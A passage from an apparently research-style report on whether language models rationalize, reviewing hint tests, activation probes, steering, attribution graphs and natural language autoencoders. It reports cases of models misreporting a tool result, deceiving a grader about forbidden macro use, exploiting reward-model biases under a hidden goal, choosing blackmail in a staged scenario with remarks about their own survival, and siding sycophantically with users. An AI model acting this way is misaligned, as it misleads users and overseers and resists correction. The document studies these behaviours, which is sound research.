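Training also affects what models report. By default, the smaller Qwen almost always denied an injection. After Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only 0.8% without one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B detects an injection and names it in largely different layers. Removing the direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Models learn in training to deny having thoughts, so a model that reports no influence may still have some information about that influence.

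### Training models to explain themselves

Developers could train models to report influences on their answers, but the models might only learn to repeat the explanations they were given. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, examined this possibility with a form of the hint test. They showed Qwen3-8B a question with a hint and trained it to predict how its answer would change without the hint. They took the correct predictions from the model's behaviour before this training.

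The training also changed some of the model's answers, so some of the explanations it had learned from no longer matched its behaviour. When its old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model described its new behaviour 79% of the time. It did so 82% of the time when judging who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, and 63% of the time when deciding whether to refuse a request. This only worked if another part of the training kept the model's answers fairly close to the originals.

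Guo and colleagues also taught the model arbitrary answers to nonsense questions. It then predicted how a hint would affect those answers with 90.5% accuracy, although it had received no explanations for them. A copy that had never seen the questions did no better than chance. When the researchers changed the model's activations in ways that shifted its answer, its explanation usually shifted in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89.

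Wu's models could detect a swap by comparing text, but this model had to get the answer it would have given without the hint from its own computation, because that answer appeared nowhere in the conversation. This is good evidence that the model has a limited kind of self-knowledge. The link between the activations for answers and explanations also supports this conclusion.

The model may still be able to predict its answers without being able to identify what caused them. To predict the effect of removing a hint, it could simply answer the question again without the hint. The test also specified which influence to consider. With the loan model, someone would first have to suspect that nationality affected its decisions and ask about it. Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single kind of cue, so it is unclear whether a model trained this way could report a preference it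 had learned from reward if nobody named the preference first.

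## Can a fixed conclusion be read from a model's activations?

Researchers can often predict a language model's answer from its activations before the model has written any reasoning. This lets them look directly for an answer fixed in advance, which they cannot do from the text alone. But an early answer may still be correct, and predicting an answer is easier than finding out why the model favours it.

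### A direction for yes and no

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, asked five small chat models four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a statement followed from a description, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the model then wrote its reasoning and answer.

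The researchers recorded the activations at that final colon, when the model had read the question but written nothing. They sorted 500 training questions by the answer the model went on to give, and averaged the activations in each group. Their probe is the difference between the two averages:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The researchers predicted the answer to a new question by measuring the cosine similarity between the model's activations and a direction w, which is the average activations before a yes minus the average before a no. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and averaged (3, 1) before the model answered yes and (1, 2) before it answered no. Then w is (2, −1). A question with activations (4, 1) has a similarity of 0.76 with w, and one with activations (1, 3) has a similarity of −0.14, so the model is more likely to answer yes to the first question. The researchers shuffled whether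 option A or B meant yes, so the probe could not succeed by detecting a preference for a letter.

They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen yes above a randomly chosen no. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The table shows the range of scores across the five models and the models' average accuracy on each task.

| Task | Probe's AUC | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
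|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | 78% | 80% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99 to 1.00 | 86% | 86% |
| Sport | 0.81 to 0.96 | 72% | 82% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | 69% | 78% |

The probes did more than detect the correct answer. Gemma 2 2B got only 77% of the anachronism questions right, so a probe that detected only the correct answer would have scored roughly 0.8. The actual probe scored 0.997, so it must also have predicted most of the model's mistakes.

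Cox and colleagues think the probes did worse on logical deduction because models work out those answers while they write. This is plausible, but reasoning helped almost as much on the sport questions, where the probes did much better. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning and also had the best probe.

### An early answer can be harmless

If a model already has its answer before it reasons, deleting the reasoning should make little difference to the answer. Cox and colleagues tested this by replacing the reasoning with three dots on questions the models had answered correctly. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. Both exceptions were on sport, and in one of them Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers.

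But when the researchers inserted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. So a "pre-committed" answer may be only provisional, and may change when the text in the model's context supports a different one.

One sentence in the anachronism task describes a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. Most people would see the problem immediately and only then explain that the battle took place in 1945. Their explanation would come after the conclusion, but it would still be true, and a reader could check it. Cox and colleagues add that it would be inefficient for a model to work out an answer it already has. A confident model can also recover from a mistake in its reasoning by returning to its original answer.

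An early answer does harm when it is wrong and the model still generates reasoning to support it. It can also mislead a reader who takes a page of reasoning as evidence that the model considered reasons to reject the answer.

### Pushing the answer the other way

To test whether the direction w also affects the answer, Cox and colleagues took questions that the models had answered correctly and steered them toward the opposite answer. At every word the model wrote, they changed its activations x to

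x + αw

where α sets the strength of the push and is negative when pushing toward no. For comparison, they pushed with the same force in a random direction at right angles to w.

Steering along w changed more answers than random steering in every combination of model and task. Random steering also had a sizeable effect. At high strengths it changed about half the answers, as one would expect if the model could no longer reason and had to guess between two options. The difference between steering along w and random steering was clearest in the two largest models, where random steering changed fewer answers.

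The steered models still gave reasons. One model had correctly rejected a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi as implausible. When the researchers steered it toward yes, it accepted the sentence and wrote that Messi is a basketball player. Another model had to say whether Ada won a golf tournament in which Mel finished above Ada. It wrote that "Mel finished above Ada, which means Ada finished above Mel", and concluded that Ada could have come first.

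In other cases the reasons were true, but the conclusion did not follow from them. For example, a model was told that limes were the cheapest fruit. It repeated this fact, then called the same statement implausible.

GPT-5-mini classified the reasoning behind a random sample of 200 changed answers. In 47 cases, a false premise supported the new answer, and in 40 the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow. Another 108 had both faults, and GPT-5-mini mistakenly judged the remaining 5 to be sound. When it classified the sample again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time. In most of the sample, then, the model's reasoning was incoherent rather than a neat excuse for the new answer, and this happened more often as the researchers pushed harder.

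Cox and colleagues call the false premises confabulation, though these are false claims about the subject, not false accounts of why the model answered as it did. They do resemble rationalization, because the model seems to invent premises to support its conclusion. But the direction w may represent something like "plausible" rather than "I will answer yes". Cox and colleagues favour this interpretation, partly because the words most closely associated with the anachronism direction include "impossible". A model that sees a sentence as plausible might then reason in good faith from a distorted impression.

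The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have pushed the model directly toward "yes" or "no", which could explain the conclusions that did not follow from the reasoning. The researchers could have checked this by switching off the steering just before the answer, but they left that for future work. Their experiment therefore shows that a direction present before the reasoning can influence the answer, but not that a decision made at the colon normally does.

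The effect was much weaker in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained by reward to reason at length before answering. Its probes scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there steering along w changed hardly any more answers than random steering. Cox and colleagues suggest that such a model settles most of its answers while it reasons. If so, today's reasoning models may start with a fixed conclusion less often than small chat models do. But this result comes from a single model, and the steering method may not have suited it.

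### Predicting when a model will follow a hint

The yes-or-no probes detect which answer a model will give, whatever the reason. Mirtaheri and Belkin wanted to detect answers caused by a hint. Their two most relevant labels for responses in the hint test are "motivated", where the model switched to the hinted answer, and "aligned", where it would have given that answer anyway.

The researchers tested Qwen 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The hint was an expert's opinion, a data tag or an answer the model had supposedly already given. For the expert and data-tag hints, they removed responses whose reasoning contained words such as "hint" or "expert", because they wanted cases a reader would find hard to spot. They then trained a more flexible probe, which can pick up patterns that no single direction captures, and tested it on new questions.

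These probes could predict which responses would be motivated before the model had written anything, with an AUC of 65% to 82%. An earlier study, *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models*, found that probes on activations from early in an older Qwen model's reasoning could predict whether the model would follow a hint.

These scores are well above chance, but too low to judge individual responses. A probe with an AUC of 75% could flag about 68% of motivated responses while wrongly flagging about 32% of the others. If one response in five is motivated, out of 1,000 responses the probe would flag 136 correctly and 256 wrongly, so only about a third of its flags would be correct.

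Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to recover which option the hint had pointed to. On general-knowledge questions with an expert's hint, probes on one of Qwen's middle layers were 99% accurate at the start of the reasoning. Midway through, accuracy fell nearly to the 25% expected from guessing, then rose to 95% near the end. The hint remains accessible to the model throughout, so the dip does not mean that the information was lost. The later rise suggests that the model returned to the hint as it approached its answer, although its reasoning never mentioned a hint.

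However, the probes could recover the hinted option at the end of the reasoning even when the model had not followed the hint, so this trace is not evidence that the hint decided the answer. Similarly, a person who considers a friend's advice and rejects it still remembers the advice.

### How demanding was the comparison?

Mirtaheri and Belkin compared their probes with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the full prompt, reasoning and answer. It had to distinguish motivated responses from aligned ones, which end in the same answer. Probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano, and probes applied afterwards did better.

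GPT-5-nano's instructions explained what the hint was, where it appeared and which answer it favoured, but it had seen no labelled examples. The probes had learned from thousands of them, all from the same model answering the same kind of question with the same kind of hint. The researchers had also removed many of the responses that would have been easiest for a reader to catch. A stronger model, or one trained on the same labelled examples, would have been a harder baseline to beat. The result shows that activations contain useful information about a hint's influence, but not that probes are better than the best available reader.

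It is also unclear what the probes detect. A probe could separate motivated responses from aligned ones just by detecting whether the hint disagrees with the answer the model was already inclined to give. The yes-or-no probe results suggest that models are often inclined toward an answer before any reasoning.

Separating motivated responses from all others is harder, because the probe must also predict whether the model will follow the hint. It could do this by detecting uncertainty, since an unsure model is more likely to follow an expert, and by Bayes' rule it often should. The probe could also have learned which kinds of questions make models easy to sway. Hints changed more answers on commonsense questions than on algebra. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained separate probes for each set of questions, so the probes couldn't rely on differences between sets, but questions within a set can also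 differ in how easily hints change the answers.

All of these would predict a switch without revealing anything like a motive. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that they do not know which features their probes rely on.

### Working backward from the user's answer

Tracing the steps of a calculation can show more than a prediction does. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5, though the model cannot calculate this cosine without a calculator. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4.

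The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and that multiplying by 5 gave 4. On the page this looks like a calculation that happened to confirm the user's answer. (In radians, the cosine is actually about 0.76.)

To find out where the 0.8 came from, the researchers built an attribution graph, a map of which parts of a model's computation contributed to which others. They first trained a more readable substitute for parts of the network. It had 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognizable concept such as a word or a number. They then traced which features led to the next word. The graph showed that the model got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5, the number it was going to multiply by.

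Such a graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original. When they suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model moved away from answering 0.8. They also changed the answer the user suggested, and the model consistently produced reasoning that ended at the new one.

The result was different when the model could do the calculation. When asked for the square root of 0.64, it worked out the square root of 64 and reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested, though with some second-guessing. With the cosine, it had no result of its own to check the user's answer against. This difference fits Kunda's view that people accept an unwelcome conclusion when they cannot build a case against it.

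Lindsey and colleagues call the cosine case motivated reasoning. It is also post-hoc rationalization as this report uses the term, because the conclusion was fixed before the step that appears to support it. It is the clearest case of either in a model's internal computation, since the researchers identified the steps and changed them. But they selected this example and already had a good idea of what they would find. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The graph also does not explain why the model attended to the user's answer, because the method does not trace how a model selects which earlier words to use.

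### Turning activations into sentences

Probes can only detect what researchers have thought to look for, and attribution graphs take a lot of work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that describes activations in ordinary English.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, takes the activations at a single point in a text and writes a short description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the original activations. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

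1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared error from always guessing the mean)

If guessing the mean gave an error of 10 and the reconstruction gave an error of 3, the fraction would be 0.7. The tools trained for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score well without being true, or even readable. To get readable English, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude guessed what a model might be thinking about as it read a text. During later training, they penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style of those summaries.

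They used the tool to investigate a strange behavior in Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, although it had been instructed to report results accurately.

The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, and later used this stored answer in place of the tool's result. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool ran, and they influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did. The descriptions mentioned deception only when the model wrote the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model noticed the conflict but had not planned to deceive.

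The early answer in this case was correct, and the tool was wrong. The model's report was still misleading, because a user would assume that the tool had returned 491. If the user had asked for the tool as an independent check, they would not have received one.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can produce a good reconstruction even if part of it is false. In their example, a description says that an internal state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activations, so the second could be false without lowering the score. Replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might not lower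 the score much either.

Šekrst and Geld compare this to a witness who describes a suspect well enough for the police to pick that person out of a line-up. The description may be accurate, but it doesn't establish what the suspect did on the night of the crime.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But the pattern was noisy, and they tested only claims about the text the model was reading. Deleting false claims on a related subject also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score measures closeness rather than truth.

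An experiment on a smaller model supports the criticism. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) describes training one of these tools for Qwen 2.5 7B on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. The tool explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one trained normally, although 99.3% of its claims about the text were implausible. One likely reason is that the false summaries still usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A tool trained only on the part of each summary about that word explained 67%.

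Even the normally trained tool for Qwen made plausible claims only 7.6% of the time. The tool for Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, but mainly on broad themes. About 64% of its claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 24% of its claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the descriptions can be wrong, and recommend looking for repeated themes and checking them by other methods. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the tool, gives the same warning, but its subtitle describes the tool as turning "Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld worry that readers will take the descriptions as testimony.

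This criticism does not undermine the case of the stored answer, because the attribution graph provided a separate check. Similarly, researchers in the swapped-face experiments could tell that an explanation was false because they had their own record of which face the person had chosen. Šekrst and Geld propose that users of these tools report the part of a description that identifies a state separately from the part that explains it, and treat the explanation as a guess until someone has tested it by intervening in the model. They also propose requiring stronger evidence when being wrong would have worse consequences.

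### Preferences learned from reward

In the hint experiments and the cosine problem, the source of the bias was in the prompt, so researchers could remove or change it and see what happened. A preference that a model has learned from reward is stored in the network and affects every response, so researchers cannot remove it by changing the prompt.

Researchers have come closest to reading such a preference in a model they trained to have a hidden goal. Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku made-up documents about the biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They then trained it, partly by reward, to exploit most of these biases and hide this.

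Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in this model that represents the biases of reward models. It was active in all 100 short chats they tested, but in only one of the same texts without the chat format. The model also tended to add a verse about the poem it had just written. When they suppressed this and related features, its probability of starting such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%.

So a goal of pleasing a grader can be visible in a model's activations and affect the model's behavior. But the documents had given the model an explicit concept of what reward models like, and the researchers knew what to look for. Finding the goal without the training data is harder. In tests by Anthropic, an automated investigator with a natural language autoencoder identified the goal 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for an investigator using other tools.

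The same model also shows why such a goal may sometimes not exist. When it recommended chocolate as an ingredient for soup, the features for reward-model biases contributed only a little, and other features that are active whenever the subject is food contributed most. Reward training had apparently given it a direct habit of mentioning chocolate. The gambling model may have learned its preference in the same way. If so, its activations might show a preference for gambles, but not that it had been rewarded for choosing them.

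Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a more explicit case. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but included a line in its instructions that said even numbers earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the tool's description of the activations at the end of that line and changed "reward" to "penalty". They then converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd numbers more often than random steering did.

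They conclude that the description had captured what the model believed about its reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that the steering may only have acted like a new instruction that even numbers carry a penalty. The behaviour was also fragile, and did not appear when the researchers used the public version of the model. The reward was written in the prompt, so this was another planted cue.

In one case with no planted cue, Claude Mythos Preview had to write a script during training without macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway and added a line to the script saying it hadn't. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about a grader and meant the line to mislead it, though the model wrote nothing about either. If the descriptions are right, the model was deceiving the grader rather than rationalizing. But descriptions of what a model was thinking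 are the hardest to check, and these don't show whether earlier rewards had taught it to think this way.

No one has yet used these methods to identify a preference that ordinary reward training gave a model and show that it slanted the model's reasoning. Howe and Carroll's models would be good candidates for this test because the researchers know which conclusion each copy was rewarded for, but their evidence comes from what the models wrote, not from their activations.

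## How could one test a model for rationalization?

An experimenter can test a model for rationalization by changing which conclusion it favours and checking whether its reasons change to match. The six tests proposed below adapt experiments on people. Researchers have tried most parts of these tests on models, but nobody seems to have run all six on the same model.

| Test | Input | Measure | Control | Likely false alarm | Tried on models? |
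|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | The same case twice, with the favoured side reversed | Net switches toward the favoured side, and how often the reasoning admits the influence | A neutral version, and repeated runs of every version | The reversal also changes the evidence | Yes |
| Flawed argument | One weak argument, offered for each conclusion in turn | How often the model accepts it, and how long it examines it | Cases where the model starts with no leaning | One conclusion really is less plausible | Only near versions |
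| Swap | A false statement about which option the model chose, with its earlier reasons deleted | Objections, and which option the new reasons fit | A true statement in the same words | The model reads the message as a request to argue | Yes, except for coding the reasons |
| Prediction | The model's stated reason and a new case | How far the reason helps an observer predict the model's choice | Prediction without the reason, or with another model's reason | The model answers partly at random, or the observer ignores the reason | Yes |
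| Early answer | Activations from before the reasoning starts | Whether a probe predicts the answer and steering changes it | Steering in a random direction | The model simply knows the answer | Yes, but not in this combination |
| Opposite training | Copies rewarded for opposite conclusions, and versions saved during training | How differently they judge the same case | A copy from before the training | The training taught the copies different facts | In part |

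### Reversing the favoured side

In the reversal test, the model judges the same case twice and only the favoured side changes. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about cleaning. Every prompt contained both people's full accounts, and the researchers varied only which account they labelled the user's and which came first. The model had to answer "You" or "Them".

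A model that judged only the dispute would side with the same person regardless of which one was labelled the user. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B leaned toward the user in all 60 disputes. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, labelling a person as the user raised the log-odds that the model would side with them by 9.34 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 11,000. But GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of disputes. Because the bias can run in either direction, a model could average near zero and still be heavily biased in individual disputes.

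One-word answers can show that something influenced a model, but they contain no reasons to check for rationalization. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) also examined the models' reasons. It tested seven models on pairs of job, loan or university applications that differed in one detail. In one pair, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on a loan. When the model rejected the application, it treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem, but when it approved the application, it found that good credit outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision had changed.

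Arcuschin and colleagues counted a detail as cited even if the model dismissed it as irrelevant, but not if the model only repeated it from the application. This rule matters because some models mention more details than others. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related detail in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

The main risk is that an edit changes more than the experimenter intended, as when a new name also suggests a different career. An automatic check rejected 42% of the proposed details for reasons like this. Some unmentioned influences may also be legitimate grounds for a decision. An experimenter should therefore try the test on a planted bias. When Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants, their method found 85% of the hidden biases and never flagged a bias the model had stated openly.

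### Counting the switches

Suppose an experimenter gives a model 200 disputes, first with neutral labels and then with one side labelled as the user's. The model supports that side in 80 cases (40%) with neutral labels and in 130 (65%) with the user label, a net 50 switches. If the model's reasoning doesn't mention the label's influence in 40 of these, the label has an unacknowledged influence in 20% of the 200 cases.

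A net figure usually combines switches in both directions. For example:

| | Toward the user | Away from the user | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions whose side it is | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Reasoning does not mention it | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| All switches | 60 | 10 | 50 |

Someone who counted only the 50 unmentioned switches toward the user would report 25%. That is too high, because some of those switches happened by chance. If the label had no influence, switches in the two directions would be about equally common, so subtracting one from the other removes chance on average. Arcuschin and colleagues use McNemar's test to check whether the imbalance is too large for chance:

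(60 − 10)² / (60 + 10) = 35.7

Chance alone would give a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the influence in this example is real. With 200 cases, though, the 20% figure has a margin of error of about 7 points.

The unmentioned switches make up 20% of all cases and 80% of the net switches. Studies that use the hint test usually report the second kind of figure, which can make a model look bad even if hints rarely change its answers.

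### Why one run is not enough

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a model sides with a certain person 40% of the time, regardless of the labels. If the experimenter runs each version once, the model will appear to switch toward that person by chance in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of cases, or 48 of the 200.

Young ran each question once without a hint and compared that answer with the answers given with each of the six hints. If the answer without a hint was unusual for the model, several hints could appear to have changed its answer when they hadn't. Mirtaheri and Belkin made their models always choose the most likely next word. This removes the randomness, but a small change in wording can still change the answer when two options are almost equally likely.

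Running each version many times shows how often the model gives a particular answer to each. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used 30 runs per version. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They counted an edit as effective if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if it moved the rate by at most 15, and they excluded edits in between. These limits are sensible because with 30 runs per version, the difference between two rates near 50% has a margin of error of about 25 points.

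*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) ran each question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without. It kept the questions where the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. With 100 runs per condition, the margin of error on that difference can reach 14 points, so a few questions may have qualified by chance.

Even with repeated runs, researchers cannot explain every individual answer. If the user's label raises support in one dispute from 40% to 65%, it made the difference in at least 25 of every 65 favourable answers, but nobody can tell which ones, just as nobody could tell which shoppers were influenced in the stocking experiment.

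### Asking a copy that does not know

Outside an experiment, people see a model's answer but not the one it would have given without the biasing information. They could ask the model to disregard that information. Christian and Mazor tested this in January 2026 with 65 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. They wrote versions of each decision for men and women of four races, and a blinded version that omitted both race and gender. The table shows how far, on average, the models' log-odds of answering yes were from their log-odds on the blinded version.

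| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a rewritten version without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones, even where it reduced the differences between groups. People also struggle to reconstruct what they would have thought without a piece of information, which psychologists study as hindsight bias.

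Unlike a person, a model can consult a copy of itself that lacks the information it is supposed to ignore. Christian and Mazor gave Qwen and GPT-4.1 a tool for sending questions to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 used it 24% of the time. The questions they sent often still contained "he" or "she", so the researchers supplied properly blinded answers instead. Both models' decisions were then closer to the blinded ones than they had been without any instruction, and no significant bias for or against any group remained.

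The method worked less well on the disputes, where the blinded copy saw labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 accepted its copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it did not. Qwen did so 94% and 89% of the time. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, meaning that they sided with the user despite having an unbiased verdict in front of them. The gap shows that the user's identity still mattered, but it is harder to say whether the models knowingly overruled their copies, because they answered in one word and gave no reasons.

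An experimenter could ask both the model and its blinded copy for their reasoning. If the model tends to produce a new argument only when the copy's conclusion goes against the user, that argument is probably a rationalization.

Blinding cannot remove a preference learned from reward, so a fresh copy of the gambling model would probably recommend the gamble too. A version saved before the reward training could serve as the blinded copy, although it would also lack everything else the model learned since.

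### One bad argument for both sides

The students who read about the death penalty found flaws mainly in the study they disliked. An experimenter could look for the same double standard in the gambling model by giving it the argument "A friend took the treasure path and came back happy, so it is the better path" and, in a separate conversation, the same argument for the sure path. Both arguments rest on a single case, so an even-handed reasoner should treat them alike. The experimenter would record how often the model accepts each argument, whether it names the flaw, and how many words it writes about the argument.

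One could also measure scrutiny by counting how often a model expresses doubt. Macar and colleagues found that a reasoning model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when given a hint. The model often writes this word before reconsidering a step. But a hint can also give a model good reason to be more confident, so fewer doubts are not always a bad sign.

No published study seems to have run the full test on a model, though some come close. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes giving models arguments against a proposal and asking how many were relevant. Some prompts said the model had already decided on the proposal, and others said it had not. *DERELAB* (2026) measured confirmation bias when models received evidence against an earlier belief. The bias was significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, and one of the two exceptions depended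 on the order of the questions.

As with Maya and Tom, a reasoner may doubt an argument more because its conclusion seems unlikely. The experimenter can reduce this problem by choosing cases where the model picks each answer about half the time before anything makes it favour a side. Thaler's experiment on people used the same idea.

### Swapping the choice

The swap test would use Wu's version in which the conversation includes the model's choice but not its reasons, because some models accepted far more swaps that way. Wu also included a control in which the user named the model's actual choice in the same words, to separate the effect of the swap from the effect of asking again.

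Wu classified the models' replies only as detecting the swap, accepting it or ambiguous. For human participants, raters also judged whether the reasons fitted the original response or the swapped one, and it would be informative to do the same for models. If a reply contains praise for details found only in the swapped response, the model is defending a choice it did not make. Reasons that describe the original response suggest that the model's first assessment still has some effect. General praise does not distinguish between these cases.

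A model that defends a swapped response may simply be doing what the user asked. To check this, the experimenter could say that a different model had chosen the response and ask for the response's strengths. The result would resemble choice blindness only if the model defended the response more strongly when told the choice was its own. Using pairs of responses for which the model has a clear and repeatable preference also helps, because Wu found that models accept swaps more readily when their preference is weak.

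### Do the reasons predict new choices?

A reason that really guided one choice should guide similar ones. If a model rejects a loan application because the applicant's income is too low, it should reject other applicants with the same income unless something else differs.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models. Each model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. The researchers then chose a real case from the same data that differed in one or two features. Five other models predicted the first model's answer to the new case, with and without its explanation. The researchers measured

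gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors that explanations remove. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6%.

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so the men died both times. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have expected it to drive straight on again. The principle looks like a rationalization, although the model answered each version only once.

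Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Some of these failures don't indicate a dishonest explanation, since nobody can fully predict a model that answers partly at random. Mayne and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B repeatedly and estimated that perfect explanations could have achieved a gain of 78%, compared with the 36% they measured. Randomness therefore explains part of the shortfall but not most of it.

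Observers can also fail to predict a model's answer because the explanation lacks the information they need. An explanation that a hummingbird outweighs a pea does not reveal what the model thinks a banknote weighs, so it cannot help with a question about peas and banknotes. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) raises the problem that models acting as observers can make predictions without using the explanation. Experimenters can use human readers as a check, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both people and models as observers.

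As in the experiment with the job applicant, it is important to compare a model's explanations of itself with outsiders' guesses. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by even less for the other families, so most of it did not depend on the model explaining itself. Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage of self-explanations as evidence of self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage in a different test. They trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change behaviour, and each learned to predict the other as well as it predicted itself.

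A rationalization can pass the prediction test if it always supports the same conclusion. "The only serious danger is missing out" correctly predicts that the gambling model will gamble again. The test must therefore include new cases where the stated reason no longer supports the favoured conclusion. For example, the user could say that they have no use for treasure, so there is nothing to miss. If the model still recommends the gamble and gives another reason, the first reason was probably not guiding it.

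Another method is to remove a stated reason and see whether the decision changes. In a staged scenario, four reasoning models sometimes chose blackmail and wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Macar and colleagues regenerated the reasoning until statements like this no longer appeared. The decision to blackmail hardly changed, while removing the sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The models' remarks about survival therefore seem to have been mostly after-the-fact justification.

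### Early answers and opposite rewards

None of these tests shows when a model reached its conclusion. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) points out that if a hint changes a model's answer and the model's reasoning doesn't mention the hint, this does not establish that the model chose the answer before reasoning.

A probe can often detect a model's early answer, but that answer may reflect ordinary knowledge. Running the probe on both versions of a reversed case would help test for this. If the early answer changes when only the user's label changes, knowledge of the dispute cannot explain the change. The experimenter can then steer the model toward the opposite answer, stop before it writes its verdict, and see whether new reasons appear. Mirtaheri and Belkin did the probing with hints and suggested steering as a next step.

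Reading a model's activations without changing them may not be enough to test for rationalization. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for reading another model's activations, including a natural language autoencoder. None of the tools improved Claude's predictions of which edits would change the other model's behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions often mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

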